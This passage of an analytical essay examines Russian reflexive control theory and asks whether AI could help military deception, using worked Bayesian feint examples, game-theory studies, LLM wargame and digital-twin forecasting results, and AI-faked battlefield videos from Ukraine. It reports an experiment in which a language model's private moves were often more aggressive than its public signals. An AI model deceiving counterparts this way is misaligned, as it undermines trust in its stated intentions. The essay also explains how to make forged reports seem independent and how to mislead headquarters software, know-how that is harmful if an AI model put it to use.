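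The Finnish researchers Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela have a different explanation for the theory's absence from the hybrid war debate. They suggest that Russian authors may leave it out on purpose, so that hybrid war looks like a foreign invention, but concede that this is difficult to prove. Saíz Lasheras answers with a remark by the American Sovietologist Raymond Garthoff that the Soviets could not risk misleading their own officers merely to mislead the West. Saíz Lasheras's argument seems better, because on the Finnish hypothesis both the presence and the absence of the term would confirm that Russia uses the theory.

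But Saíz Lasheras also overstates his case. Although the theory is absent from one debate, Ionov, Komov and Chausov wrote about it in military journals, for commanders rather than mathematicians. Saíz Lasheras does not discuss the two standard studies, by Chotikul and Vasara, and tells readers to study Lefebvre first. He also takes a political side by calling the Ukrainian revolution of 2014 a coup, which may affect his reading of Crimea.

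Thomas reports that in 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin argued in the *Journal of the Academy of Military Science* that the army should create a special force, with its own staff and equipment, to study opponents and advise commanders on reflexive control. Their proposal may be the best evidence of the method's status at the time. They evidently took the method seriously, but they wrote as if no such force yet existed.

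## How does chosen information change a decision, and where could AI help?

The special force that Kazakov and Kirishin wanted would have had to work out how one more piece of information changes what a particular commander does. Probability theory offers a simple way to do this. In an invented battle, a defender holds a northern and a southern sector and has one reserve brigade, which can cover only one of them. From what it knows so far, the defender gives an attack in the north a probability of 0.4 and an attack in the south 0.6. Losing either sector would be equally bad, so the reserve waits in the south and will move only if the probability of a northern attack rises above 0.5.

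### One report, then another

A patrol now reports trucks and bridging equipment moving in the north. How far this should change the defender's mind depends on how likely such a report would be in each case. The defender thinks there is a 0.8 chance of seeing this activity if the north is the real target. If the south is the target, the chance is 0.3, because armies move trucks for many reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance and compares the products:

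- North: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- South: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- Probability of a northern attack: 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.18) = 0.64

The defender sends its reserve north. But suppose the attacker staged the trucks and strikes in the south. The defender's arithmetic was correct, but it was wrong to assume that the probability of receiving this report before a southern attack was 0.3. If the attacker always stages a northern show before attacking in the south, that probability is 1. Had the defender known this, the report would have lowered its estimate of the probability of a northern attack to 0.35.

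Few defenders would know that much, but a suspicious one might raise their estimate of the chance of a misleading report from 0.3 to 0.65. With the same trucks, the southern product becomes 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39, the probability of a northern attack is 0.32 ÷ 0.71 = 0.45, and the reserve stays where it is. If the other numbers are fixed, the defender moves the reserve only when they put the chance of a misleading report below about 0.53. The deception therefore depends on how easily the defender thinks the attacker could have produced the evidence.

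Then a listening post picks up radio traffic in the north, which the suspicious defender considers exactly as informative as the trucks. If the two reports are independent, the defender can apply the rule again. The northern product is 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.256, the southern one is 0.39 × 0.65 = 0.2535, and the probability of a northern attack is 0.502, so the reserve goes north. But if a single deception staff produced both the trucks and the radio traffic, the second report would have followed the first wherever the real attack was coming, so it adds no information and the probability stays at 0.45. Even a 4 per cent chance that one source lies behind both reports would bring the probability back below 0.5.

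A deceiver therefore gains a great deal by making agreeing reports appear independent. If the defender treats five of these weak reports as independent, they raise the probability to 0.65, slightly more than a single report did with the trusting defender.

Changing a belief may not change the decision. If losing the south would be twice as bad for the defender as losing the north, the defender should move the reserve only when a northern attack is more than twice as likely as a southern one, which means a probability above 0.67. At 0.64, the trusting defender would think a northern attack more likely but should still not move the reserve. Garvin (2017), a US Army major, makes a similar point in *Reflexive Control by Design*. Garvin argues that a controller must understand when, why and how the other side will accept risk, and that manipulating how it sees the truth works better than plain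 falsehood.

Thomas reproduces a list of mechanisms that Clifford Reid compiled from Soviet sources, and it can be read in the same way. A false image of the situation changes the probabilities. Reid also lists giving the opponent a goal, for instance by making a threat to which it must rationally respond, and this changes what the opponent stands to lose.

### What the attacker risks

Suppose the attacker plans to strike in the south, where the reserve is waiting, and has a 0.3 chance of success without a feint. If it stages a feint in the north and the defender believes it, the chance rises to 0.8. If the defender recognizes the feint, the chance falls to 0.1, because the attacker has diverted troops to the trucks and revealed that the south is the real target.

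Chausov measures a plan's risk as the difference between its situational and guaranteed effectiveness, which for the feint is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This is the size of the possible loss but not its likelihood, so a commander must also estimate the chance of exposure. If that chance is *e*, the feint's average success is 0.8 × (1 − *e*) + 0.1 × *e*, or 0.8 − 0.7*e*. This is better than 0.3 as long as *e* is below 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71.

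On these figures, a feint is worth trying even when it will probably fail, which helps explain why armies keep trying feints. It also means that a long list of attempts is poor evidence that the method is reliable. A commander who insists on the best guaranteed result, as Lefebvre's early critics did, would never feint, because a feint guarantees only 0.1, compared with 0.3 without one. The average also treats a single battle as if the commander could fight it many times, and a commander who can't survive the bad outcome has good reason to refuse the gamble.

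Software could improve the attacker's odds by making exposure less likely or less damaging. If a few forged messages replaced the trucks, the attacker would lose fewer troops to a failed feint, and the 0.1 would rise towards 0.3, the point at which the feint could do no harm and would always be worth trying. The figure would probably not reach 0.3, because a defender who recognises a northern fake learns something about the south, however easy the fake was to make.

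### Feints and games of belief

In the invented battle, the defender simply picks 0.3 or 0.65. In a real contest, the figure should depend on how often attackers feint, which should in turn depend on what defenders believe. Hendricks and McAfee (2006) modelled this in *Feints* as a game in which an attacker divides its resources between two places and the defender sees only a noisy signal of the division.

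They found that the attacker's best behaviour depends on how revealing the signal is. When it reveals little, the attacker always puts most of its resources into the real attack and a smaller share into a feint. When it reveals a lot, small feints don't fool the defender, so the attacker randomises, sometimes using no feint and sometimes putting more than half of its resources into one. In both cases the defender keeps responding to the signal, even though it knows that feints happen, because if it ignored the signal, the attacker would stop using feints and the signal would become reliable again.

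Their Second World War example is the Allied landing in Normandy. The Allies invented an army group under General Patton opposite Calais, with inflatable tanks and a stream of radio messages for the Germans to intercept. After the invasion began, they kept dropping two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed near Calais after the landing.

Hendricks and McAfee also found that once a signal is already revealing, making it more revealing helps the attacker, because the defender will notice the attacker's feints more reliably. This is compatible with Ionov's warning about better reconnaissance, since a satellite that shows the defender every truck will also show the trucks the attacker wants seen.

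In this model, a feint carries information only if it uses resources the attacker could have spent on the real attack. Hendricks and McAfee cite earlier results showing that rational opponents ignore messages that take no resources to send when one side's gain is the other's loss. A forged document that takes almost no resources to produce is close to such a message. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains how such lies can still work. If some players are naive, a sophisticated liar can exploit them and, in some versions of the game, occasionally fool a sophisticated opponent too. AI forgeries should therefore work best before their targets realise how easy forgery has become.

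Lefebvre's own theory of reflexive games predicts the choices agents actually make rather than the best ones, according to the abstract of his *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory* (1998). Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, credits Lefebvre with the idea of shaping a partner's beliefs but describes the early models as algebraic and qualitative. They had no payoffs (numbers for what each player gains or loses) and no equilibrium (a set of choices that no player wants to change alone), so the notation can't yield a threshold like 0.5 or show which move is better.

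Dmitry Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili supplied the missing parts from 2003 onwards. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) defines a reflexive game as one in which players act on a hierarchy of beliefs. Each player has beliefs about the facts, about what every other player believes, and so on. A "phantom" agent is an opponent as another player imagines it. In the invented battle, the real attacker is going south, but the defender sends its reserve to meet a phantom attacker who is going north. An informational equilibrium is a set of actions in which every player, real or phantom, makes the best reply to what it expects the others to do.

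Informational control then means choosing, from the beliefs a controller can bring about, those that lead to the equilibrium it likes best. Novikov calls such an equilibrium stable if what the players observe matches what they expected. A stable equilibrium can rest on a false belief, which lasts until something contradicts it. The defender keeps expecting a northern attack while it sees trucks in the north and quiet in the south, and stops when shells land in the south. By then the attacker no longer needs the false belief, provided the reserve can't get back in time.

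Novikov uses the term "reflexive control" more narrowly than the military writers do. He applies it only to messages about what the opponents believe, and calls a message about the facts "informational regulation". The trucks would be informational regulation. A planted staff paper showing that the attacker believes the south is strongly held would be reflexive control, because the defender would conclude that the attacker will avoid the south.

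The depth of such reasoning has practical limits. Novikov reports that in one class of two-player games, reasoning beyond the second level brings no benefit. He also cites experiments in which most people reason only one or two levels deep. In one experiment, players choose a number, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The most common answers are 33, the best reply to random choices averaging 50, and 22, the best reply to 33. These results count against the Russian view that the highest degree of reflex wins.

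Novikov acknowledges that the agents in these models accept a message without asking why someone sent it, and that the models do not explain how beliefs form. The suspicious defender who raised 0.3 to 0.65 did ask why the message was sent. Novikov directs the Moscow institute where this work developed and used language models to collect his material, so his claims about who was first need checking. But he has no obvious reason to invent weaknesses in his own school. The mathematics has also drawn military interest. In *Game-theoretical modeling of confrontation between the parties based on the reflexive control* (2018), Vasiliev, Kazakov and Tarakanov, who worked at a Russian Air Force academy, applied a model of this kind to distributing weapons among targets, though the article does not show that commanders use such a tool.

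### Steering with the truth

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who cannot lie. In its example, a prosecutor who only wants convictions faces a judge who believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result in full. A fully accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. It then incriminates 60 per cent of defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), half of whom are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty and how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

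An honest sender could use the same method to bring the reserve north in at most 80 per cent of cases (0.4 ÷ 0.5), because a rational target's beliefs must average out to where they started. With the trusting defender's figures, an honest patrol would report northern activity half the time, raising the probability to 0.64, and see nothing the other half, lowering it to 0.16, so the average would still be 0.4.

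That limit does not apply to an attacker who lies, because the deceiver gains from the target being wrong about how evidence reaches it. If an attacker stages trucks before every southern attack, a trusting defender sends its reserve the wrong way each time until it corrects its figure of 0.3. Novikov draws the same contrast and notes that Bayesian persuasion excludes planted false beliefs by construction.

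Attackers are more like liars than like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, since they already know the truth and no law makes them publish it. The result applies better to a government that chooses which of its bases foreign inspectors may visit. But it still shows that fact-checking can fail to stop manipulation, because every statement in the example is true.

### Four abilities

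The arithmetic in the invented battle shows why four abilities that AI could offer a controller would be useful. Evidence is needed to judge how well AI systems perform at each.

Predicting the target comes first, because it tells the attacker which evidence to send. The attacker has to know that the defender starts at 0.4, that it will move at 0.5, and above all whether it will treat the trucks as a 0.3 or a 0.65. Guessing that last figure wrongly cuts the attacker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.1. Forecasting what the defender will do if left alone is easy in this case, but the attacker also has to forecast how this defender will respond to something it hasn't yet seen. Software might help by comparing thousands of a commander's past statements and orders, or by playing the commander's part in a rehearsal.

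A suspicious defender needs several reports that look independent before believing a story, so a deceiver benefits from fabricating evidence that agrees. An intercepted conversation, a villager's video and a leaked supply request, for example, must all fit the same story without seeming to come from one source. People can already forge these one at a time, but AI could make it easier to produce many that are consistent with one another.

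But easy forgery also makes forged reports less convincing. Once the defender believes that reports of northern activity would arrive with a probability of 0.8 whatever the attacker plans, a report leaves the probability of a northern attack at 0.4. The attacker can no longer draw the reserve north, but true reports no longer help the defender either. If the attack does come in the north, the reserve will be in the south.

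Persuading someone in conversation is a separate ability from supplying a report, because a speaker can answer questions. Suppose the defender's intelligence chief says the trucks may be a feint. Someone the chief trusts, or a program posing as that person, could argue the 0.65 back down towards 0.3, or argue that losing the north would be worse than losing the south. The speaker also learns from the chief's objections which numbers the chief is using. This kind of persuasion can be honest, as when an ally's liaison officer argues for what he believes, and it is then a normal part of how coalitions work.

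Misleading the target's machines matters because software in a headquarters may do the multiplication. If it counts the trucks and the radio traffic as independent when one source produced both, it will display 0.502 where a careful analyst would have stayed at 0.45. The controller then only needs to know how the software counts, and doesn't have to convince anybody. An officer who treats the software's warning as a third report, as informative as the other two, will reach 0.55 because of a single deception.

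### The five-part test

An AI system could have all these abilities without making a difference to a war. An operation that uses them is militarily significant if it has:

1. a target with authority, meaning a person, staff or machine whose decision commits forces, money or policy;
2. a specific decision that the controller wants the target to make, which may be a decision to wait;
3. a route by which the chosen information will reach the target;
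4. feedback that shows the controller whether the target has responded;
5. a period in which the error pays, before the target discovers it and recovers.

Most of this is ordinary military planning. The US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines the target as the enemy decision-maker with the authority to make the desired decision, a definition taken from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.4*. It expresses the objective as something the enemy will do or not do at a critical time or place, such as keeping an armoured reserve out of the way until 36 hours after the attack begins. It calls the routes that carry information to the target "conduits", which include news media and enemy intelligence services.

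A decision to wait counts, because an enemy's delay can be as useful as its mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the Army's manual distinguishes deception that slows an enemy by increasing its uncertainty from deception that encourages a wrong decision by reducing its uncertainty. The test is stricter than the manual in one respect, because the manual also covers deception that only confuses foreign intelligence services, without aiming at any particular action. Armies have good reasons to do this, but it would fail the test on its own.

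Feedback is the most debatable requirement, since Chotikul reported Soviet experiments in which reflexive control succeeded without it. It still belongs in the test because it lets an attacker call off attacks that will probably fail. In the invented battle, with an even chance of exposure, an attacker who can't see whether the reserve has moved will launch half of its attacks with a 0.1 chance of success.

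A mass social media campaign does badly on this test. Suppose that thousands of automated accounts tell the public of a country at war that its generals are corrupt. The posts reach millions of people, but hardly any of them can move a brigade. Such a campaign usually aims for a general loss of trust rather than a specific decision. Its operators can count views and shares, but Rushing and colleagues argue that exposure and engagement are not enough to infer an effect on thinking. They would instead measure whether decisions become slower or worse. The campaign also has no date by which the distrust must have an effect.

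A campaign would do better if its posts targeted a parliament due to vote next week on sending ammunition. The legislators have the authority to make that specific decision, and the posts could influence them through letters from angry constituents. Their public statements before the vote would provide feedback, and the attacker would benefit from a mistaken decision for as long as the guns were short of shells. This campaign could use the same number of accounts as the earlier one, or even fewer.

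The test may also undervalue the slow reshaping of a target's filter, which Rushing and colleagues call a chronic effect because it builds up over weeks to years. In the invented battle, a year of posts persuading staff officers to rely on a particular news outlet might lower their estimate of its false-report rate from 0.65 to 0.3, which would decide where the reserve goes. But someone would still have to plant the story about the trucks on the right day. The campaign would prepare for an operation that could pass the test, and its operators might wait years for a chance to use it.

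A forged order for one brigade to leave a bridge at nightfall is a much smaller operation and meets every requirement, at least on paper. The decision is specific, the brigade's commander has the authority to make it, and the forgery arrives through the channel used for real orders. A drone overhead shows whether the brigade has left. The effect is brief but may last long enough. If division headquarters discovers the forgery after an hour, the brigade will need about another hour to drive back, leaving the bridge open for about two hours. The deception is useful only if the attacker has troops ready to cross in that time.

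A forged order could easily fail because of the channel it arrives through. Armies authenticate orders to guard against forgery, and a commander who doubts a message can call division headquarters to check. The deception then fails unless the attacker can also answer the call convincingly. This easy check isn't available to someone trying to judge whether a row of distant trucks is real.

In Lefebvre's account of reflexive control, the controller gives the opponent reasons for a decision. Even a successful forged order isn't a clear case, because it gives the commander the decision itself, and the commander obeys without drawing any conclusion about the battle. A false report that the units on both the brigade's flanks had withdrawn would be closer to Lefebvre's idea, because it would leave the commander to decide that the bridge was lost.

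## Can AI predict how a particular opponent will decide?

A false report that both flanks have withdrawn works only on a commander who would give up the bridge after hearing it. Another commander might send a patrol to check, or stay and fight, so the controller needs to know in advance which kind it is facing. In the Russian view, the side that models its opponent better usually wins. Language models might help with this because they learn from an enormous amount of writing about how people make decisions.

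### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model first assessed the crisis, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. It then predicted the opponent's next action and chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to anticipate the other instead of reacting. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options, but Payne gave each one a value between −95 and 1,000 to measure how far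 a forecast or signal was from the action that followed.

| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points of the action | Actions within 50 points of the signal | Wins against the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 72% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 75% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 50% | 4 of 12 |

The models that forecast better also won more games, as the doctrine would suggest. But the game's rules explain at least part of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, so a model could win by escalating without forecasting anything.

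The accuracy rates are also hard to interpret. A 50-point margin is generous at the lower end of the scale, where a forecast of border incursions (50 points) counts as accurate whether the opponent pulls back to its starting line (0) or begins an all-out conventional war (100). Payne gives no simple baseline, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move, which might do quite well in a slow crisis.

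Claude's signals were reliable at low stakes, matching its actions 84 per cent of the time below 200 points. Between 200 and 500 points, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. Its opponents had a record of recent turns showing these mismatches, but Payne reports that they failed to adapt. GPT-5.2 identified the gaps and attributed them to "poor self-calibration". Opponents did recognise cruder unreliability, rating Gemini's signals highly credible only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude's.

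Payne considers Claude's pattern a deliberate strategy, but the evidence for this is weaker than he suggests. The passage he quotes as Claude's admission is about going beyond the move Claude expected from its opponent, not beyond Claude's own signal. The effect on a target is the same whether or not the sender planned it.

The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in games without one, and lost all four that it played against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. On turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, so it predicted nothing worse than a demonstration blast. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might conceal a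 real strike, but still forecast only a limited threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the game's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2's past restraint predicted its behaviour well until restraint meant certain defeat. A controller who plants a false crisis faces the same difficulty, because the target's past behaviour may no longer predict what it will do in the new situation. Ionov advised controllers to change how much time the enemy has to decide. On this evidence, that could also make the enemy harder to predict.

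These results come from only 21 games, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. He also counts eight comeback victories in one passage and twelve in another, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

### What newer models add

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since Payne's experiment, but nobody appears to have rerun his tournament with them. The closest test of the underlying skill uses a much simpler game. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models played repeated hide-and-seek against programs with different degrees of reflex. The seeker wins if both players choose the same option, and otherwise the hider wins. The simplest programs learned which option the model tended to choose, while others reasoned about a player who was learning about them. Because the researchers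 knew the programs' rules, they could calculate what each opponent "believed" at every turn and compare it with the model's estimate.

When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief, it made the best available choice 96 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent. When GPT-5.4 had to infer the belief from past moves, its estimates were worse than a constant guess of 50 per cent, with an average squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. Asking it to state the opponent's belief before predicting the next move did not reliably improve the prediction. The test that supplied the true beliefs covered only 54 decisions in six matches, but it suggests that a language model would be more useful to a state with a spy in the enemy's headquarters than to one that can see only the enemy's moves.

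Newer models remain sensitive to how a user describes a crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. Adding language about coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, and a reminder of basic international law brought it back down to 10.9 per cent. Some change is appropriate, since real leaders also respond to threats and laws. But an analyst has to describe the situation before asking a model what an opponent will do, and these results suggest that the description could largely determine the forecast.

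The same model can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. The paper also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

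A forecasting model may still be useful if its answers vary between runs. If it predicts a threat in four runs out of five, an analyst could treat this as an 80 per cent chance of a threat. That would be justified only if opponents made threats in about 80 per cent of such cases, which an experiment without real opponents cannot show.

### Models against human players

Payne's games show how well models predict other models. The wargaming specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data on language models, not on the people who would make decisions in a real war. They suspect that the models escalate readily because they learned from the published literature on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down.

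*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. But describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. This is a serious failure for a controller, whose plan depends on whether the opposing commander is cautious or reckless.

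Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones do respond to which side they are advising. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when the acting state was North Korea. That could reflect knowledge of North Korean strategy or just the country's reputation. The researchers did not try to judge which answers were right.

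*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, measured how often models agreed with specific human choices. Six models received the same briefings and options as graduate students who had played four simulations, on subjects such as the Arctic and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second, after the situation had developed. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The models did about as well as chance in the second round.

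The students may also have been hard to predict, since another group playing the same country could have chosen differently. Ministers might have chosen differently too. Even so, the drop between rounds matters because a controller usually has to predict how an opponent will respond after events have begun.

### Copies of individuals

A more direct approach is to build a "digital twin", a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers often score a twin by dividing its accuracy by the person's own consistency, which they measure by asking the person the same questions again two weeks later, because people do not always repeat their answers. A twin that scores 100 per cent predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

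Early results on this measure were impressive. One research team interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and built twins that scored 85 per cent on a long-running American social survey. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reported 88 per cent for twins of about 2,000 Americans, built from each person's answers to about 500 questions.

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited people from the second project to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. They scored each twin from 0 to 1 by how close its answer came to the person's. The twins averaged 0.748. A model that knew only 14 demographic facts about the person, such as age, income and political party, averaged 0.746. A model with no personal information averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. The hundreds of other answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

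The twins were slightly better than the demographic version at predicting differences between people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of their human counterparts, compared with about 0.15 for the demographic version. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation between people. The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but it compared answers across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by knowing which questions most people answer in a similar way.

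Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were too rational and relied on stereotypes. Both faults would hinder a controller, since many deceptions exploit the habits and mistakes that distinguish one person from another.

Politicians might be easier to predict than survey participants because much of what they do is public. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used language models to predict how 710 named members voted on 47 important proposals. The best model scored 0.793 on a measure that combines the share of each kind of vote it correctly identified with the share of its predictions that were right. Always predicting the most common vote scored 0.666.

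This is an improvement, but the strongest predictor was the member's national party. Replacing a short list of attributes with a summary of the member's Wikipedia page did not help the larger models. The best model almost never predicted an abstention, although members abstained in about 6 per cent of votes. Abstaining is only a rough equivalent of a commander's decision to wait, but a forecaster that cannot predict inaction would be of little use to a controller who wants the opponent to delay.

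### What governments have built

Intelligence services have long tried to predict what foreign leaders will do, and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) now uses a chatbot for part of this work. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the agency spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* quotes Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, praising it as an example of building software in a "cheaper, faster fashion". His praise is about how the agency built the tool and isn't evidence that it predicts leaders well. Even if its forecasts are poor, the tool might still help analysts search a leader's record or rehearse a meeting.

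The evidence on China comes from leaked documents of the company GoLaxy, which Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University analysed. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that, according to the documents, GoLaxy built data profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the company collected millions of data points from social media, built psychological profiles and used generative AI to write messages suited to each person.

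The documents describe much more than anyone has shown GoLaxy to have done. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that GoLaxy undertook influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but only that it collected data on members of Congress. Axios could not independently verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025), and GoLaxy denied the claims. Vanderbilt has since published an archive of the material, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so other researchers can examine it.

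The documents are plausible, since the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how the Chinese state has made private companies part of its censorship, surveillance and propaganda. But a company that sells to the state has a commercial reason to exaggerate what its products can do. A profile listing a politician's opinions, allies and grievances might also help someone write a persuasive message without showing how that politician would vote after receiving it.

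US Representative Kat Cammack has claimed that Beijing has a virtual twin of her. Garely, writing in *The Spectator*, treats this as an open question but argues that officials should take the possibility seriously, because a political twin would be useful if it gave its operator even a slight advantage in predicting the real person.

### Predicting one leader in a crisis

Whether a slight advantage is useful depends on the decision. In the invented battle, a feint has a 0.8 chance of success if the defender believes it and 0.1 if the defender recognises it, while attacking without a feint has a 0.3 chance. Feinting is therefore better as long as the chance that the defender will recognise it is below about 0.71. If half of all defenders are trusting and half are suspicious, an attacker who knows nothing else should always feint, and will succeed 45 per cent of the time.

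Suppose the attacker has software that correctly identifies the defender's type 60 per cent of the time. Even when it labels the defender suspicious, the chance of exposure is only 60 per cent, so the attacker should still feint. Following the software's advice and feinting only against apparently trusting defenders would succeed just 41 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent accuracy, following the advice would raise the success rate to 48 per cent. Software slightly better than chance helps only when the attacker is already close to undecided. If 70 per cent of defenders were suspicious, the software with 60 per cent accuracy would raise the success rate from 31 to 33 per cent.

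Predicting the average decision of a group is much easier than predicting what one commander will do. If 640 out of 1,000 commanders would move their reserves after seeing the trucks, a forecaster who says "64 per cent" is right about the group without knowing anything about any individual, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. An advertiser or an election campaign can use this kind of forecast because it reaches many people and needs only some of them to respond. An attacker who needs one reserve brigade to move has to influence a particular commander and has only one attempt.

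The commander's response may also depend on details that an average leaves out, such as a recent false alarm, a trusted intelligence chief or a superior's impatience. GPT-5.2's games with deadlines suggest that someone who has behaved consistently for years may act differently when the alternative is defeat.

To predict a particular commander's decisions, an adversary would ideally have a record of many past ones, including what the commander knew, believed and did each time. Digital twins of survey participants required about two and a half hours of answers from each person, which a foreign general would not provide, and still performed only slightly better than demographic profiles.

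Speeches and interviews are easier to collect, but Garely notes that they reproduce the public image that politicians and their advisers have manufactured. Panda and Reddie similarly note that governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires opponents to believe them. Private material, such as staff papers, intercepted calls and minutes of meetings, reveals more. An adversary who obtained all of it would already know a great deal about the target without AI, although software could help search it. Even this material would cover no more than one or two serious crises for most leaders, because few have faced more.

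People who make the same decision repeatedly are easier to predict. A force that sends decoys past the same air defence batteries every night can observe hundreds of decisions about when to fire, and can test its forecast the following night. It may not need a general-purpose language model to make these forecasts. In the hide-and-seek experiments, a predictor that Xie and colleagues trained specifically for the game outperformed GPT-5.4 on the same histories of play.

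## Can AI fabricate evidence that commanders and governments act on?

A controller who can predict what evidence would sway a commander still has to produce it and deliver it believably. Generative AI has made producing it much easier. One person can now make a video of soldiers in a town they never entered, clone a minister's voice, or alter a satellite image by typing a request. People have made many such fakes in wartime, but there is much less evidence that any of them changed a commander's or government's decision.

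### Captured towns on video

The best-documented fakes concern Ukrainian towns that the Russian army claims to hold. Even before generative AI, small Russian groups would slip between Ukrainian positions, unfurl a flag in front of a drone's camera, and then flee or die. The Russian side would present the footage as proof that it controlled the town. By 2026 some units were fabricating the footage with AI instead of sending soldiers.

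In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, Bern (2026) reports that analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the war in Ukraine, found at least 35 suspicious videos from between 1 June and 30 August. Commercial detection software rated at least ten of them as AI-altered with high confidence. On 31 August, Ukraine still controlled most of the settlements that Russian sources had claimed with such footage.

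The fakes include real landmarks, which Bern considers deliberate. Outside analysts check war footage largely by geolocation, matching the buildings, roads and tree lines in a video with satellite images. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* describes a July clip in which somebody had inserted a soldier with a Russian flag into footage from a reconnaissance drone. Geolocation correctly identifies where the drone was flying, but it can't show that the soldier was there.

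Russian sources have also used the technique to deny losses. On 12 August Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had liberated 26 settlements in the Oleksandrivka area. Two days later a Russian source posted footage that supposedly showed Russian soldiers still holding several of them. The software rated scenes from six places as altered.

It is less clear who is trying to deceive whom. Bern calls the videos part of a deliberate cognitive warfare campaign, and Khomenko, a journalist at the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that ISW had already seen a broader information campaign behind them in May. But Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's geospatial team, told the Financial Times that individual combat units make and spread the videos on their own initiative, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the newspaper's investigation, *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim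 territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). The two views are compatible if units make the videos and the Russian Ministry of Defence reposts the ones it likes, as it has done several times. In that case, though, unit commanders would be deceiving their own superiors first.

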